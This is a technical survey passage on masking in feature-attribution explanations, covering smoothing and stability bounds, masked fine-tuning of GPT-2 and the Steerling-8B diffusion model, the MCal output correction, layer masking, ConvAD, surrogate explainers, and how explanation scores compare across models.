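The experiments used 2,000 ImageNet images, each cut into 196 patches, and 10,653 tweets. Each explanation was the top quarter of features. On the vision models, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the two gradient-based methods, and all four beat a random selection. The methods were harder to distinguish on RoBERTa. Soft stability gave informative results at much larger radii than MuS could, though for a weaker property. MuS was competitive on RoBERTa at small radii, but only with λ = 1/8.

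### What mild smoothing does

Soft stability doesn't require smoothing, but Jin and colleagues find that a little smoothing often raises the stability rate. Their analysis splits the classifier's output on a masked input into contributions from single features, pairs, triples and so on, each present only when all its features are visible. Averaging over random masks multiplies a contribution from m features by λ^m, the chance that the mask keeps all of them. At λ = 0.8, this leaves 80% of a single feature's contribution, 64% of a pair's and 33% of a five-feature group's. The combined effect of "hardly" and "superb" therefore shrinks more than the effect of either word alone.

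From this they derive a lower bound on the rate:

before smoothing: τ_r ≥ 1 − Q/γ

after smoothing: τ_r ≥ 1 − λQ/γ

Q is the sum of the sizes of the contributions that revealed features can add, each weighted by how likely it is to appear. The distance to the decision boundary, γ, is the change in output needed to switch the class. If the first bound is 0.70, smoothing with λ = 0.8 raises it to 0.76.

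The published formula for Q counts only combinations of revealed features and leaves out combinations of a revealed feature with a selected one, such as "hardly" with "superb". Adding them makes Q larger but doesn't affect the factor λ, because smoothing shrinks their contributions at least as much as those already counted.

A more serious limitation is that the bound keeps γ fixed, although smoothing can also bring the output closer to the decision boundary. If smoothing shrinks both the changes in output and the distance to the boundary by the same factor, every prediction stays the same, and so does the rate.

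The case for mild smoothing therefore rests mostly on the experiments. With λ of at least 0.5, stability generally improved, most clearly for the two ResNets and more for RoBERTa than for the vision transformer. The tests used 200 images and 200 tweets. Each explanation was a random quarter of the features, so the tests don't measure the gain for LIME or SHAP. According to the early draft, more smoothing doesn't always give a higher rate, and strong smoothing may make attributions less faithful to the model's decision process.

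### What a stable explanation can leave out

The toy classifier checks only whether a review contains "superb" or "masterpiece". If a review contains both, "superb" alone is a perfectly stable explanation, because no other words can change the class while "superb" is visible. But this explanation omits "masterpiece", which has exactly the same effect on the classifier.

Stability also concerns only the predicted class, so a stable explanation can omit most of what makes the model confident. For the review with ten mildly approving words, "pleasant" alone is stable at every radius, because each added approving word raises the output. Yet the other nine words account for nine-tenths of the rise from 0.50 to 0.95.

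Stability also does not penalise irrelevant features. Any set that contains a stable explanation is itself stable, so an explanation can include any number of unused features.

A biased response to masking can produce stability. The brain-scan classifier of Sridhar and colleagues tends to predict "healthy" when patches are missing, so on a healthy scan, almost any selection of patches may keep its class as others are restored. Comparing the stability rate with that of randomly selected patches would help to reveal this. A certified radius from MuS does not rule it out, because the theorem holds for every classifier, including one that gives the same answer to every input.

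## Masked training in generative language models

The explanations so far have mostly covered one prediction per input, such as the class of a photograph. A language model that writes text makes a new prediction for every token, and each may depend on different words. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news sentence about the US Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty. GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, needs only the earlier words "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality". Predicting later words in the sentence requires different sets of earlier words.

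Leave-one-out still takes fairly little compute, because running the model once with a prompt word hidden gives new probabilities for every token of a fixed answer. But a search for a short sufficient subset proceeds differently for each output token, so explaining a 200-token answer takes 200 searches.

Networks that select features and then predict from them, as in sufficient subset training, don't extend easily to text generation. A transformer computes one internal representation of each word and reuses it for all later predictions. Suppose the explanation of the tenth word includes the seventh word but not the third. The representation of the seventh word contains information from the third, so that information leaks into the prediction. Computing separate representations for each prediction would prevent the leak, but the computation would grow with the cube of the text's length instead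 of the square.

Next-word models also have no trained symbol for a missing word. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on text containing MASK tokens, whereas GPT-2 was always given every word before the one it had to predict. When Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-2 only the word "the", marked as coming later than the first position, its top prediction for the next word was "the" again.

### Fine-tuning GPT-2 with missing words

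Conditional sampling also applies to next-word prediction. If the second word is hidden, the prediction for the third averages over everything the second could have been:

p(y₃ | y₁) = Σ f(y₃ | y₁, y₂ = k) × f(y₂ = k | y₁)

Here f is the model's output on complete text, and the sum runs over every word k in the vocabulary. A model is compatible if its direct output on the incomplete text matches this average. With many gaps the sum is far too long to compute, so Vafa and colleagues train the model to give the answer directly, by maximising

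E[ Σ log f(yₜ | the words in S that come before yₜ) ]

The sum runs over positions t, and the average is over training texts and random sets S of visible words. This is masked training with the next word as the label, so its ideal solution is the true probability of the next word given the visible ones. Blocking attention to a word at every layer hides it. The other words keep their positions, and the gap between positions replaces a MASK token.

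If every set S were equally likely, training would again leave out short contexts, so Vafa and colleagues show the model the complete text half the time and otherwise choose the number of visible tokens uniformly at random. Fine-tuning the 774-million-parameter version took 15 hours on one graphics processor.

They also trained small models on an artificial language for which the correct probabilities are known. Each text has 17 random binary digits followed by whichever digit is in the majority. If only one digit is visible and it is a 1, the probability that 1 is the majority digit is about 0.60. Models trained with missing digits gave probabilities close to the correct ones, while a model trained only on complete texts was far too confident after seeing a few digits. Both kinds of model predicted complete texts equally well. This is good evidence that masked training can make explanations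 measurable, at least in a simple language.

The search is greedy. It starts from the last word before the prediction, tries adding each of the other words, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the token being explained. It repeats this until that token is the model's top prediction. For example, with "dogs" visible, adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, while adding "hungry" gives it 0.13. On GPT-2, a search took 0.3 seconds on average, compared with more than a minute for trying every subset.

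The main test used 175 prompts built around word pairs such as Japan and Tokyo. In each prompt, an irrelevant sentence separated the first word from the place where GPT-2 had to produce the second. GPT-2 gave the same answer with and without the irrelevant sentence, so a good explanation should leave it out. The other methods ranked the words, which were then added in that order until GPT-2 gave its original answer.

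| Method | Tokens needed, original → fine-tuned GPT-2 | Explanations free of the irrelevant sentence, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 13.1 → 7.1 | 30 → 43 |
| Attention, all layers | 19.5 → 14.5 | 2 → 2 |
| Attention, last layer | 20.1 → 16.7 | 3 → 13 |
| Gradient size | 24.8 → 22.5 | 8 → 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 34.9 → 28.1 | 0 → 0 |

Greedy search is designed to find short explanations, so its advantage in length is expected. On the 40 prompts where the researchers could find the true minimum, its explanations averaged 1.2 times that length. Checking whether explanations include words from the irrelevant sentence is a more independent test, although shorter explanations have fewer chances to include one. Even after fine-tuning, 57 per cent of the greedy explanations included at least one word from that sentence.

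Fine-tuning nearly halved the length of the greedy explanations. The original GPT-2 may have needed extra words just to make a fragment resemble ordinary text, or the fine-tuned model may be better at guessing from little evidence. Fine-tuning also exposed GPT-2 to more web text, and there was no comparison model fine-tuned on the same text without gaps. The same comparison is missing from the evidence on whether training with gaps worsens prediction on complete text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 18.3 to 17.1, but Vafa and colleagues attribute this to the test text resembling the fine-tuning text.

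The plausibility test used 107 story passages. One person ranked the words that would help someone guess the final word, and another person saw the ranked words one at a time until they guessed it. The greedy explanations overlapped most with the words people needed, scoring 0.25 compared with 0.20 for attention averaged over all layers, where 1 is a perfect match. Attention matched people better over the first five words, but greedy search did better overall because it needed only 17.9 tokens on average, compared with 48.7 for attention.

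### Masked diffusion and Steerling-8B

Masked training can also start in pretraining. Guide Labs announced Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, in February 2026. Its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in June. The team includes Andreas Madsen, who developed masked fine-tuning for RoBERTa.

Steerling is a masked diffusion model. Instead of always predicting the next word, it learns to restore hidden ones:

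1. Draw a masking rate t between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with MASK with probability t.
3. Predict the original token at every masked position.
4. Average −log p(original token | masked text) over the masked positions, and update the weights to reduce it.

To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 MASK tokens and fills them in one at a time, starting with the position where it is most confident. Then it moves to the next block of 64. The prediction at each position can use the whole current block and all earlier blocks, but not later ones.

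Replacing a prompt word with MASK therefore repeats an operation used throughout training. The symbol stands for an unknown word, not the absence of a word. If someone hides "Japan" in a prompt that asks for a capital, a well-trained model should spread probability over the capitals of the countries that might have been named.

Instruction tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to answer requests, could undo some of this. LLaDA, an earlier masked diffusion model, masks only the answers at that stage. Guide Labs also masks the prompts, because producing an explanation involves hiding words in the prompt, but computes the prediction loss only on the answers.

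### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness by two conditions, which Guide Labs calls validity and agreement. Validity means that training covered the interventions. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of every intervention to within a chosen tolerance ξ, so that |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the measured change in a token's logit and Δ̂ is the change calculated from the scores alone.

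Suppose "Japan" has a score of 3.0 and "capital" a score of 1.5. Their sum, 4.5, is the predicted drop in the logit of "Tokyo" when both words are hidden. If the logit falls by 4.1, the error is 0.4, and the attribution passes only if ξ is at least 0.4.

Attribution scores can't always match the effects of masking, even when the model is fully familiar with masked inputs. A simplified version of the toy classifier outputs 1 if "superb" or "masterpiece" is present and 0 otherwise. When an input contains both words, hiding one doesn't change the output, so each word's score should be 0. Hiding both lowers the output by 1, so the scores should add up to 1. The best compromise gives each word ⅓, which leaves an error of ⅓ on every intervention. No attribution with one score per word can describe this model more accurately, however the model was trained.

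Steerling's input attribution uses integrated gradients, with the MASK embedding as the baseline. In the toy case, written as f = a + b − ab, a path from both words hidden to both visible gives each word a score of ½. The scores correctly add up to the effect of hiding both words, but hiding either one alone has no effect, so each score is wrong by ½. Only the two ends of the path are states the model trained on, although Guide Labs argue that the whole path is. The points in between blend the MASK embedding with that of a word such as "Japan", and these blends never occur in training.

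The evidence for Steerling's input attribution consists of examples: a shaded prompt in the technical report and an interactive demonstration in Guide Labs' announcement. The report's four interpretability measures all concern the concept module, a different part of the model that routes predictions through about 34,000 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones. None of them involves hiding prompt words and comparing the result with the attribution scores. Guide Labs says masked training is enough to make a model inherently interpretable for input attribution, but its argument supports only the validity of the scores, and their agreement with the effects of hiding words still needs to be tested.

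### What masking costs

Steerling's base model averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times more compute, averaged 57.8 per cent. Those six ranged from 48.2 (LLaMA 2 7B) to 67.3 (OLMo 2 7B). Steerling's average was about 11 per cent lower in relative terms, close to the 10 per cent that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4 per cent average of five comparable models.

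These comparisons can't show how much masking reduces performance, because the models also differ in their data, compute and design. Guide Labs ran a more controlled experiment, training next-word and masked diffusion models of many sizes, with and without the concept module. They describe the module's effect on the relation between compute and loss as a small, fixed offset, but this doesn't measure the effect of masking. Comparing the two kinds of model would come closer to isolating that effect, but Guide Labs don't rank them against each other because the loss is exact for next-word models and only an estimated bound for diffusion models. LLaDA's average of 61.8, slightly above LLaMA 3 8B's 60.0, does suggest that masked training is compatible with good performance.

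Too much masking lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. During pretraining, Guide Labs gradually raised the typical masking rate from 20 to 80 per cent, and MMLU scores began to fall around the halfway point. Guide Labs then continued training from the final checkpoint in two ways. With uniform masking rates, the MMLU score rose from 29.8 to 41.6 per cent. With rates around 80 per cent, it fell to 28.0 per cent, although mathematics scores were slightly better than with uniform rates. Short sufficient subsets leave most of the input masked, so preparing a model for them may interfere with teaching it facts.

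### Random masks and chosen masks

Training on masked inputs prepares a model to make predictions when a word is missing, which is what an explainer tests when it masks a word. However, an explainer chooses words for their effect on the prediction, so its masked inputs may differ from the randomly masked ones used in training.

Some of the masks an explainer needs are very rare in training. Steerling's pretraining scheme draws a separate masking rate for each block of 64 tokens, and even if the rates are uniform, they average out over a long prompt. In a prompt of ten blocks, the chance that at most 5 per cent of the tokens are hidden is about one in a billion, and so is the chance that at most 5 per cent are visible. Leave-one-out needs masks that hide very few tokens, and short sufficient subsets need masks that leave very few visible. Instruction tuning makes both kinds common because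 it draws one rate for the whole conversation. A model can still predict well from masks that were rare in training. Completely visible prompts are even rarer under the block scheme, yet the base model handles them well enough to answer benchmark questions.

Selecting masks by search is the harder problem, because training keeps the error small only on average over random masks. If the average KL divergence from the correct prediction is 0.01 nats, the worst 1 per cent of masks could still have an average error of 1 nat, and a search can find such masks far more often than chance would. With 1,000 words of context, greedy search compares about 1,000 candidates at its first step and keeps the one that gives the highest probability. This favours words that matter, but also words for which the model's masked prediction happens to be too high.

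Madsen and colleagues tested whether inputs masked by explanation methods resembled those RoBERTa was trained on, and most appeared to. They point out that Vafa and colleagues had not run such a test on GPT-2. The RoBERTa result is encouraging for Steerling, but the classifiers tested were less than a twentieth of Steerling's size.

The compatibility formula suggests a more direct check, because a masked diffusion model can fill its own gaps. Researchers can hide the words that an explainer picked in the last block of a prompt and record the model's prediction. They can then have the model fill those gaps many times and average its predictions over the completed prompts. This average should match the first prediction. If the two differ more for an explainer's masks than for random masks that hide the same number of words, training on random masks has not prepared the model for that explainer.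 Gaps in earlier blocks would need a correction, since the model fills them without using the blocks that follow.

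## Correcting masked predictions without retraining the model

Masked training produces a different network from the one someone wanted to explain, and it isn't an option for anyone who can only query the model. Several methods instead leave the trained weights unchanged. Some correct the network's outputs or change how it processes missing features, and others train a second network to work alongside it.

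### MCal

In the brain-scan example, black patches pushed predictions towards "healthy". If the push is about the same for every scan, subtracting it should restore the right answers. Sridhar and colleagues propose a method called MCal that learns such a correction from examples. It takes the logits z that the frozen network produces for a masked input and replaces them with

R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a square table of weights with one row per class and b is one offset per class. With four classes, that makes 20 numbers to learn.

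Fitting W and b requires running the frozen network on complete inputs and on masked copies. The fitted values minimise the cross-entropy between the corrected masked prediction and the class the network chose for the complete input, so no true labels are needed. The bias usually grows with the share of the input that is masked, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate map for each masking rate and using the one whose rate is closest to the input's. In their tests of different sample sizes, each fit took at most five seconds.

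In their illustration, the correction raises a masked scan's predicted probability of "tumour" from 30 to 60 per cent. An offset that does this multiplies the odds of a tumour by 3.5. It would raise a masked scan that starts at 5 per cent to only 16 per cent, so the prediction would still be "healthy".

The fit is a convex problem, which means that any local minimum of the loss is also a global one. For a masked input whose complete version got class c, the loss is

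−(w_c · z + b_c) + log Σ exp(w_k · z + b_k)

where w_k is the row of W for class k and the sum runs over classes. The first part is linear in W and b. The second is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions, which is always convex, and adding up convex losses over many examples gives another convex loss. The argument depends on z being fixed. If training could also change the network's weights, z would depend on them in a complicated way and the guarantee would be lost.

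Sridhar and colleagues also say that training always converges to the same solution, but this is slightly too strong. Adding the same numbers to every row of W leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so many maps are equally good. If some map separates the classes perfectly, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the weights grow.

### Eight medical datasets

The comparison covers a vision transformer on scans and microscope images, Llama 3.1 8B on exam questions, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on tabular data. The table gives Sridhar and colleagues' figures for missingness bias (the KL divergence between class shares on masked and ordinary inputs). Lower values are better.

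| Dataset | No correction | Other filler | Architecture | Retraining | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.00067 | 0.00743 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.0267 | 0.00882 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.154 | 0.0219 | 0.00429 |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.0268 | 0.170 | 0.00094 |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.00901 |
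| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0814 | 0.00559 | 0.00501 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.213 | 0.00568 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (fetal heart traces) | 0.106 | 0.0702 | 0.285 | 0.00661 | 0.00335 |

"Other filler" means using the average colour for images, deleting the masked words from text, and using column averages for tables. "Architecture" means blocking attention in the transformers and using XGBoost's own handling of missing values. "Retraining" means fine-tuning while masking each feature with probability one half.

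MCal had the lowest bias on seven datasets. On Brain MRI, retraining reduced the bias to about an eleventh of MCal's, so changing the weights can reduce bias more than correcting the outputs does.

The comparison gives MCal an advantage, because it used up to 16 maps, each for one masking rate, while retraining produced one network for all rates. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single map for all rates typically does worse than retraining. Anyone computing an explanation knows how much they have masked, so using the masking rate is legitimate, but a retrained network could also train on a wider range of rates. Retraining barely changed the bias on the two text datasets, which may reflect how well the fine-tuning of an eight-billion-parameter model went more than how well retraining works in general.

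Some corrections can remove most of the class skew without changing the weights, but temperature scaling is not one of them. It divides every logit by the same positive number, so it can't change which logit is largest, and on seven of the datasets it left the bias almost unchanged. (On MedMCQA the reported bias rose from 0.189 to 0.781, which a positive temperature couldn't cause.) In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) address the related problem of unreliable confidence. They prove that poor probability estimates on masked inputs harm explanations, and propose ReCalX to recalibrate the probabilities.

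The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. On Brain MRI, LIME and SHAP had lower (better) sufficiency after the correction. But MCal's training pulls every masked prediction towards the original class, whichever patches are missing, so sufficiency might improve even for a random ranking of patches. Comprehensiveness also fell. Sridhar and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness, but by the usual convention lower comprehensiveness means worse explanations.

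Sridhar and colleagues also show individual cases. LIME gave less weight to the borders of brain scans, where tumours are less likely to be. For an exam question put to GPT-4o-mini, "hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained importance and "suprapubic" lost some. The researchers say that medical experts still need to check such changes and that further tests of faithfulness are needed.

### What a correction to the outputs can't repair

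MCal uses only the network's logits. If a masked scan with a visible tumour and a masked healthy scan produce the same logits, and so the same 30 per cent probability of a tumour, MCal might raise both to 60 per cent, but it can't separate them. If black squares around the tumour stopped the network from detecting it, no correction to the network's outputs can recover that evidence. The class totals could still be correct, so accuracy on masked inputs is a better check than the bias score. Sridhar and colleagues found that accuracy generally improved or stayed competitive, so useful evidence must often have survived in the logits. But MCal is trained to match the network's own predictions on complete inputs, so mistakes in those predictions can make its corrections wrong.

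An offset alone also does surprisingly little to an attribution. In leave-one-out, every masked copy has one feature missing, so all copies get the same correction. If the model has two classes and the correction multiplies the odds by 3.5 each time, every score changes but the ranking doesn't. For Shapley values computed on logits, an offset that depends only on how many features are missing adds the same amount to every feature's score. To change these rankings, MCal has to use W to rescale or mix the logits. (Shapley values computed on probabilities can change order even with a plain offset, because the curve from logits to probabilities isn't straight.)

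MCal also needs the output scores, which aren't available for some commercial models. And W grows with the square of the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, W and b together have about a million entries. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, they would have ten billion, more than the total number of parameters in Llama 3.1 8B. A map this large will overfit if it is trained on too few examples. Sridhar and colleagues suggest penalizing large weights or using a diagonal W. In their comparison, however, the standard diagonal method had a bias of 0.127 on Brain MRI, slightly worse than no correction.

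### Letting the network skip part of the input

Correcting the outputs would be unnecessary if the network could ignore the missing region. A vision transformer can nearly do this, because it can drop masked patches from its input. When Jain and colleagues removed half of each ImageNet photograph, the transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes, while the ResNet's collapsed into a few. When a transformer prediction did change, it was usually to a related class, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Training the transformer with patches missing hardly changed its behaviour.

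Other results, however, suggest that transformers still need masked training. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, blocked attention to missing patches, which hides them just as completely, and concluded that training with random masks was still important. They measured how much the predicted probabilities differed from those for the full image, whereas Jain and colleagues mostly looked at the predicted class, which can stay the same while its probability changes. In the table above, blocking attention on Brain MRI left a bias of 0.140. Some of that may be a reasonable response, since a scan without its tumour patches does look healthier. But skipping patches doesn't guarantee that a transformer will predict well from the rest.

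Convolutional networks are harder to adapt, because they slide small filters across a complete grid of pixels. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced layer masking, which carries the mask through the network along with the image. At each convolutional or pooling layer, it does the following:

1. Set the masked positions to zero, then fill a strip along the mask's edge with averages of the neighbouring visible values. The strip is as wide as the layer's filter.
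2. Apply the layer as usual.
3. Mark an output position as visible if any position that fed into it was visible.

Near the end, where the network normally averages over the whole image, layer masking averages over only the visible positions. The strip matters because a sudden change from image to zeros would activate the filters that detect edges.

The next table gives the area under the accuracy curve for a ResNet-50 as 16-by-16-pixel patches are removed. A larger area means that the model stays accurate with more patches removed.

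| Masking | Random patches first | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

With black or grey patches, removing random parts of the image hurt the model's predictions more than removing the most relevant parts. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the scattered holes, which resemble a maze or a crossword. With layer masking, removing the most relevant parts hurt predictions more, as it should. Layer masking also kept accuracy above 70 per cent with up to half of the image removed.

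Layer masking also improved LIME's explanations. After LIME's 20 top-ranked patches were removed, accuracy was 70.1 per cent when LIME had used black patches, 60.9 per cent with grey and 33.4 per cent with layer masking (lower is better). The test replaced the removed patches with grey, which if anything should have favoured the explanations made with grey.

Layer masking also makes a network less likely to recognise a masked object, such as a pair of sunglasses, from the shape of the hole, a problem that random masked training may not fix. To measure this, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked each object along its exact outline, then cut the mask into four pieces, swapped them between opposite corners and measured accuracy again. Layer masking had the lowest accuracy with the intact outline and the highest with the broken one, so the network was relying on the outline least. A ResNet-50 trained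 with grey patches handled grey masking well, but still seemed to recognise some objects, including sunglasses, from the outline of the hole. It makes sense that training with random patches doesn't stop a network from using outlines, because outlines are useful in ordinary photographs.

*Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) takes a simpler approach, called ConvAD, which switches off activations inside a trained convolutional network. ConvAD tracks what share of each activation's inputs was visible and sets the activation to zero unless that share is above a threshold τ. Chanchal and colleagues prove that the altered network gives exactly the same output as the original when nothing is masked. Layer masking has no such guarantee, and they report that it sometimes disagrees with the original network even on a complete image.

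The theorem covers only complete images. Zeroed activations can be as unfamiliar to the next layer as black squares are to the first, and Balasubramanian and Feizi had added their strip of neighbouring values to prevent just this problem. ConvAD also leaks along the mask's edge, where a filter covers both visible and hidden pixels and nothing can separate their effects. At τ = 0, the value in all the experiments, the formula keeps every activation that has any visible input. (The paper describes this as the strictest setting, but by its own formula it is the most lenient.)

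The experiments still support ConvAD. Chanchal and colleagues searched for minimal sufficient sets of pixels using three explanation methods, three networks and 150 images from each of three datasets. They then pasted each set onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the class stayed the same. It did so more often for sets found with ConvAD than for those found with fixed fillers or layer masking, by 30 to 40 per cent on average, which shows that ConvAD's sets depend less on one filler colour. No single filler was best everywhere. When the backgrounds were real photographs, only about a fifth of the pasted images kept the class, even for sets that had kept 90 per cent of the original confidence.

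Both methods require access to the network's internals, and neither works on a model that answers only through an interface.

### Training a copy to handle masks

Another option is to leave the original model unchanged and train a copy, called a surrogate, to predict the original's output from masked inputs. *FastSHAP* and Covert, Kim and Lee both train surrogates with the KL loss, whose best solution is the original's average prediction given the visible features. *FastSHAP* mainly uses masks that hide almost everything or almost nothing, which matter most for Shapley values. Covert, Kim and Lee choose the number of visible patches uniformly at random.

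A surrogate makes each masked prediction cheap, since one run replaces an average over many fillings. But Kernel SHAP needs more than 100,000 runs to converge for a vision transformer with 196 patches. Both papers therefore train a third network, an explainer, to output all the Shapley values at once. Write g(S) for the surrogate's probability of a class when it sees the set S, and φᵢ for the explainer's score for feature i. Training minimises the average of

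[ g(S) − g(nothing) − Σ φᵢ ]²

where the sum runs over the features in S, the masks follow the Shapley weights, and the scores must add up to g(everything) − g(nothing). The exact Shapley values minimise this loss, so nobody has to compute them in advance.

Covert, Kim and Lee prove that the average distance between the explainer's scores and the exact ones is at most

√( 2H (L − L*) )

Here L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss of the exact Shapley values, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/195, about 5.85 for 196 patches. If L exceeds L* by 0.01, the distance is at most 0.34, which is large when the scores add up to less than 1. L* is also unknown, and it is usually above zero because no sum of single scores can reproduce interactions between patches. The theorem justifies the training method, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular explanation is accurate. On three tabular datasets where exact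 values could be computed, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs to match *FastSHAP*'s accuracy.

The scores are accurate for the surrogate, but not necessarily for the original model. If the original gives a class 0.95 on the full image and the surrogate gives it 0.90, the scores account for the 0.90. Balasubramanian and Feizi object more generally that a retrained model is "only a surrogate" and so may be of little use for interpreting the original.

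Part of this objection is that the surrogate may copy the classifier imperfectly, which anyone can check by comparing the two networks on complete inputs and on masked inputs with realistic fillings. The harder part applies even to a perfect surrogate. For example, the classifier with two identical sensors ended training with weights of 2.2 and 0, so its output doesn't depend on the second sensor. A surrogate given only the second sensor's reading can still predict that output exactly, because the two readings always match. Shapley values computed from the surrogate therefore give each sensor half the credit.

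*FastSHAP* presents this as a benefit. Its explanations reflect the model's dependence on the information in a feature rather than its "algebraic" dependence on the feature's value. Equal credit is a fair answer for someone asking which measurements carry the information behind a decision. But it would be the wrong answer for an engineer who wants to know what happens when the second sensor breaks, because the classifier's output wouldn't change.

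MCal, by contrast, gives the second sensor no credit. Masking the first sensor with a zero makes the frozen classifier's logit zero whatever the second sensor reads, and a map on the logit can't make the output depend on that reading. MCal can't add a dependence on a feature that has no effect on the frozen network's logits, so it also can't recover evidence that the network failed to use. A surrogate can do both, which makes it better for estimating what the visible features reveal about a prediction but less reliable for explaining how the original network made it.

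### Training an explainer for a frozen network

A neural explanation mask also uses a second network, but this one never replaces the original's predictions. It reads the frozen network's internal representations and outputs an attribution. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train one directly on the insertion and deletion curves. Their method, Ra-NEM, repeats these steps:

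1. Score every pixel of a training image.
2. Add random noise to the scores, pick a random number k, and keep the k pixels with the highest totals.
3. Fill the rest with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or random noise, chosen at random.
4. Run the frozen network on the result, and adjust the explainer to raise the probability of the original class.

Because k is random, the average result approximates the area under the whole insertion curve. Selecting the top k pixels has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth version of the selection instead.

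Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM on four ImageNet networks and scored each attribution by its insertion area minus its deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, which averages over random masks, and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It took 0.004 seconds per image, compared with 12.8 for RISE. It ranked first on three networks but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect that it sometimes highlights the wrong part of an image because it predicts an explanation without testing it on that image.

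Because the weights never change, the explanation clearly applies to the original network. The frozen network also can't learn to decode the answer from which pixels are kept, as a jointly trained predictor can. But it responds as oddly to masked images as before, and Ra-NEM trains on the same kinds of filler that the test uses. If scattered holes make a network predict "crossword puzzle", the explainer can raise its score by keeping pixels in compact clumps, whether or not those pixels mattered. On one network, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros in the holes and 0.261 with a blur, though it beat RISE and integrated gradients with every filler.

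Møller and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes these curves measure something worth optimising. The method's training procedure would also work on a convolutional network with ConvAD switched on. If the rankings then changed a great deal, the original ones probably depended heavily on how the network responded to the filler.

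## What a change in an explanation score shows

Masked training changes the network, so explanation scores from before and after training come from two different networks as well as two sets of explanations. The scores can differ even when every explanation is correct and neither network responds oddly to masks.

Suppose two cues predict a label, and the two labels are equally common. Each cue is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Model A uses only the first cue. It gives a probability of 0.90 to the class that this cue indicates, and answers 0.50 without it. Model B, trained with masks, uses both cues. It also answers 0.90 when it sees only one. When it sees both and they agree, it gives the correct probability,

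0.9 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.988

Suppose the cues agree on an input and the explanation consists of one cue. For A that is the first cue, while for B it can be either, since B uses them equally.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the full input | 0.90 | 0.988 |
| Confidence without the top cue | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Confidence with only the top cue | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.088 |
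| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0 | 0.088 |

B scores worse on both measures, though each explanation correctly names a cue that its model relies on as much as any other. B is also the better model. Both models are right 90 per cent of the time, because B can only guess when the cues disagree, but B has a lower average cross-entropy, at 0.18 compared with 0.33 for A.

The comparison also depends on how many cues the explanation names and on which inputs are scored. If the explanation names two cues, both models have a sufficiency of 0, and B has the higher comprehensiveness, at 0.488 against 0.40 for A. On the 18 per cent of inputs where the cues disagree, B outputs 0.50, and naming the cue that favours the predicted class gives a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of −0.40. Averaged over all inputs with one cue named, B has a comprehensiveness of 0.144 and a sufficiency of 0,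 so A keeps its advantage only in comprehensiveness.

### Comparing scores across models

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with linear models. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in a model's output as features are removed one at a time. Removing the most important features first gives comprehensiveness, and removing the least important first gives sufficiency. For example, two models might add up the same four features, all equal to 1, with different weights.

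| Weights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The weights are perfect attributions for both models, so neither has a better explanation. The second model scores better on both measures because it relies mostly on one feature. Interactions between features also affect the scores. The highest comprehensiveness any ranking could reach was 0.60 for a model built from OR operations, where either of two features is enough, and 0.925 for one built from ANDs, which need both.

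Edin and colleagues found the same problem in trained language models. On one dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model but poor for the second. They list eleven studies that compare such scores across models, including Hase and colleagues' work on Counterfactual Training.

Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ranking could achieve for a given model and input, and rescale:

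normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Trying every ranking is feasible only for short texts, so beam search replaces it for longer ones. In the experiments, rescaling could change which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations.

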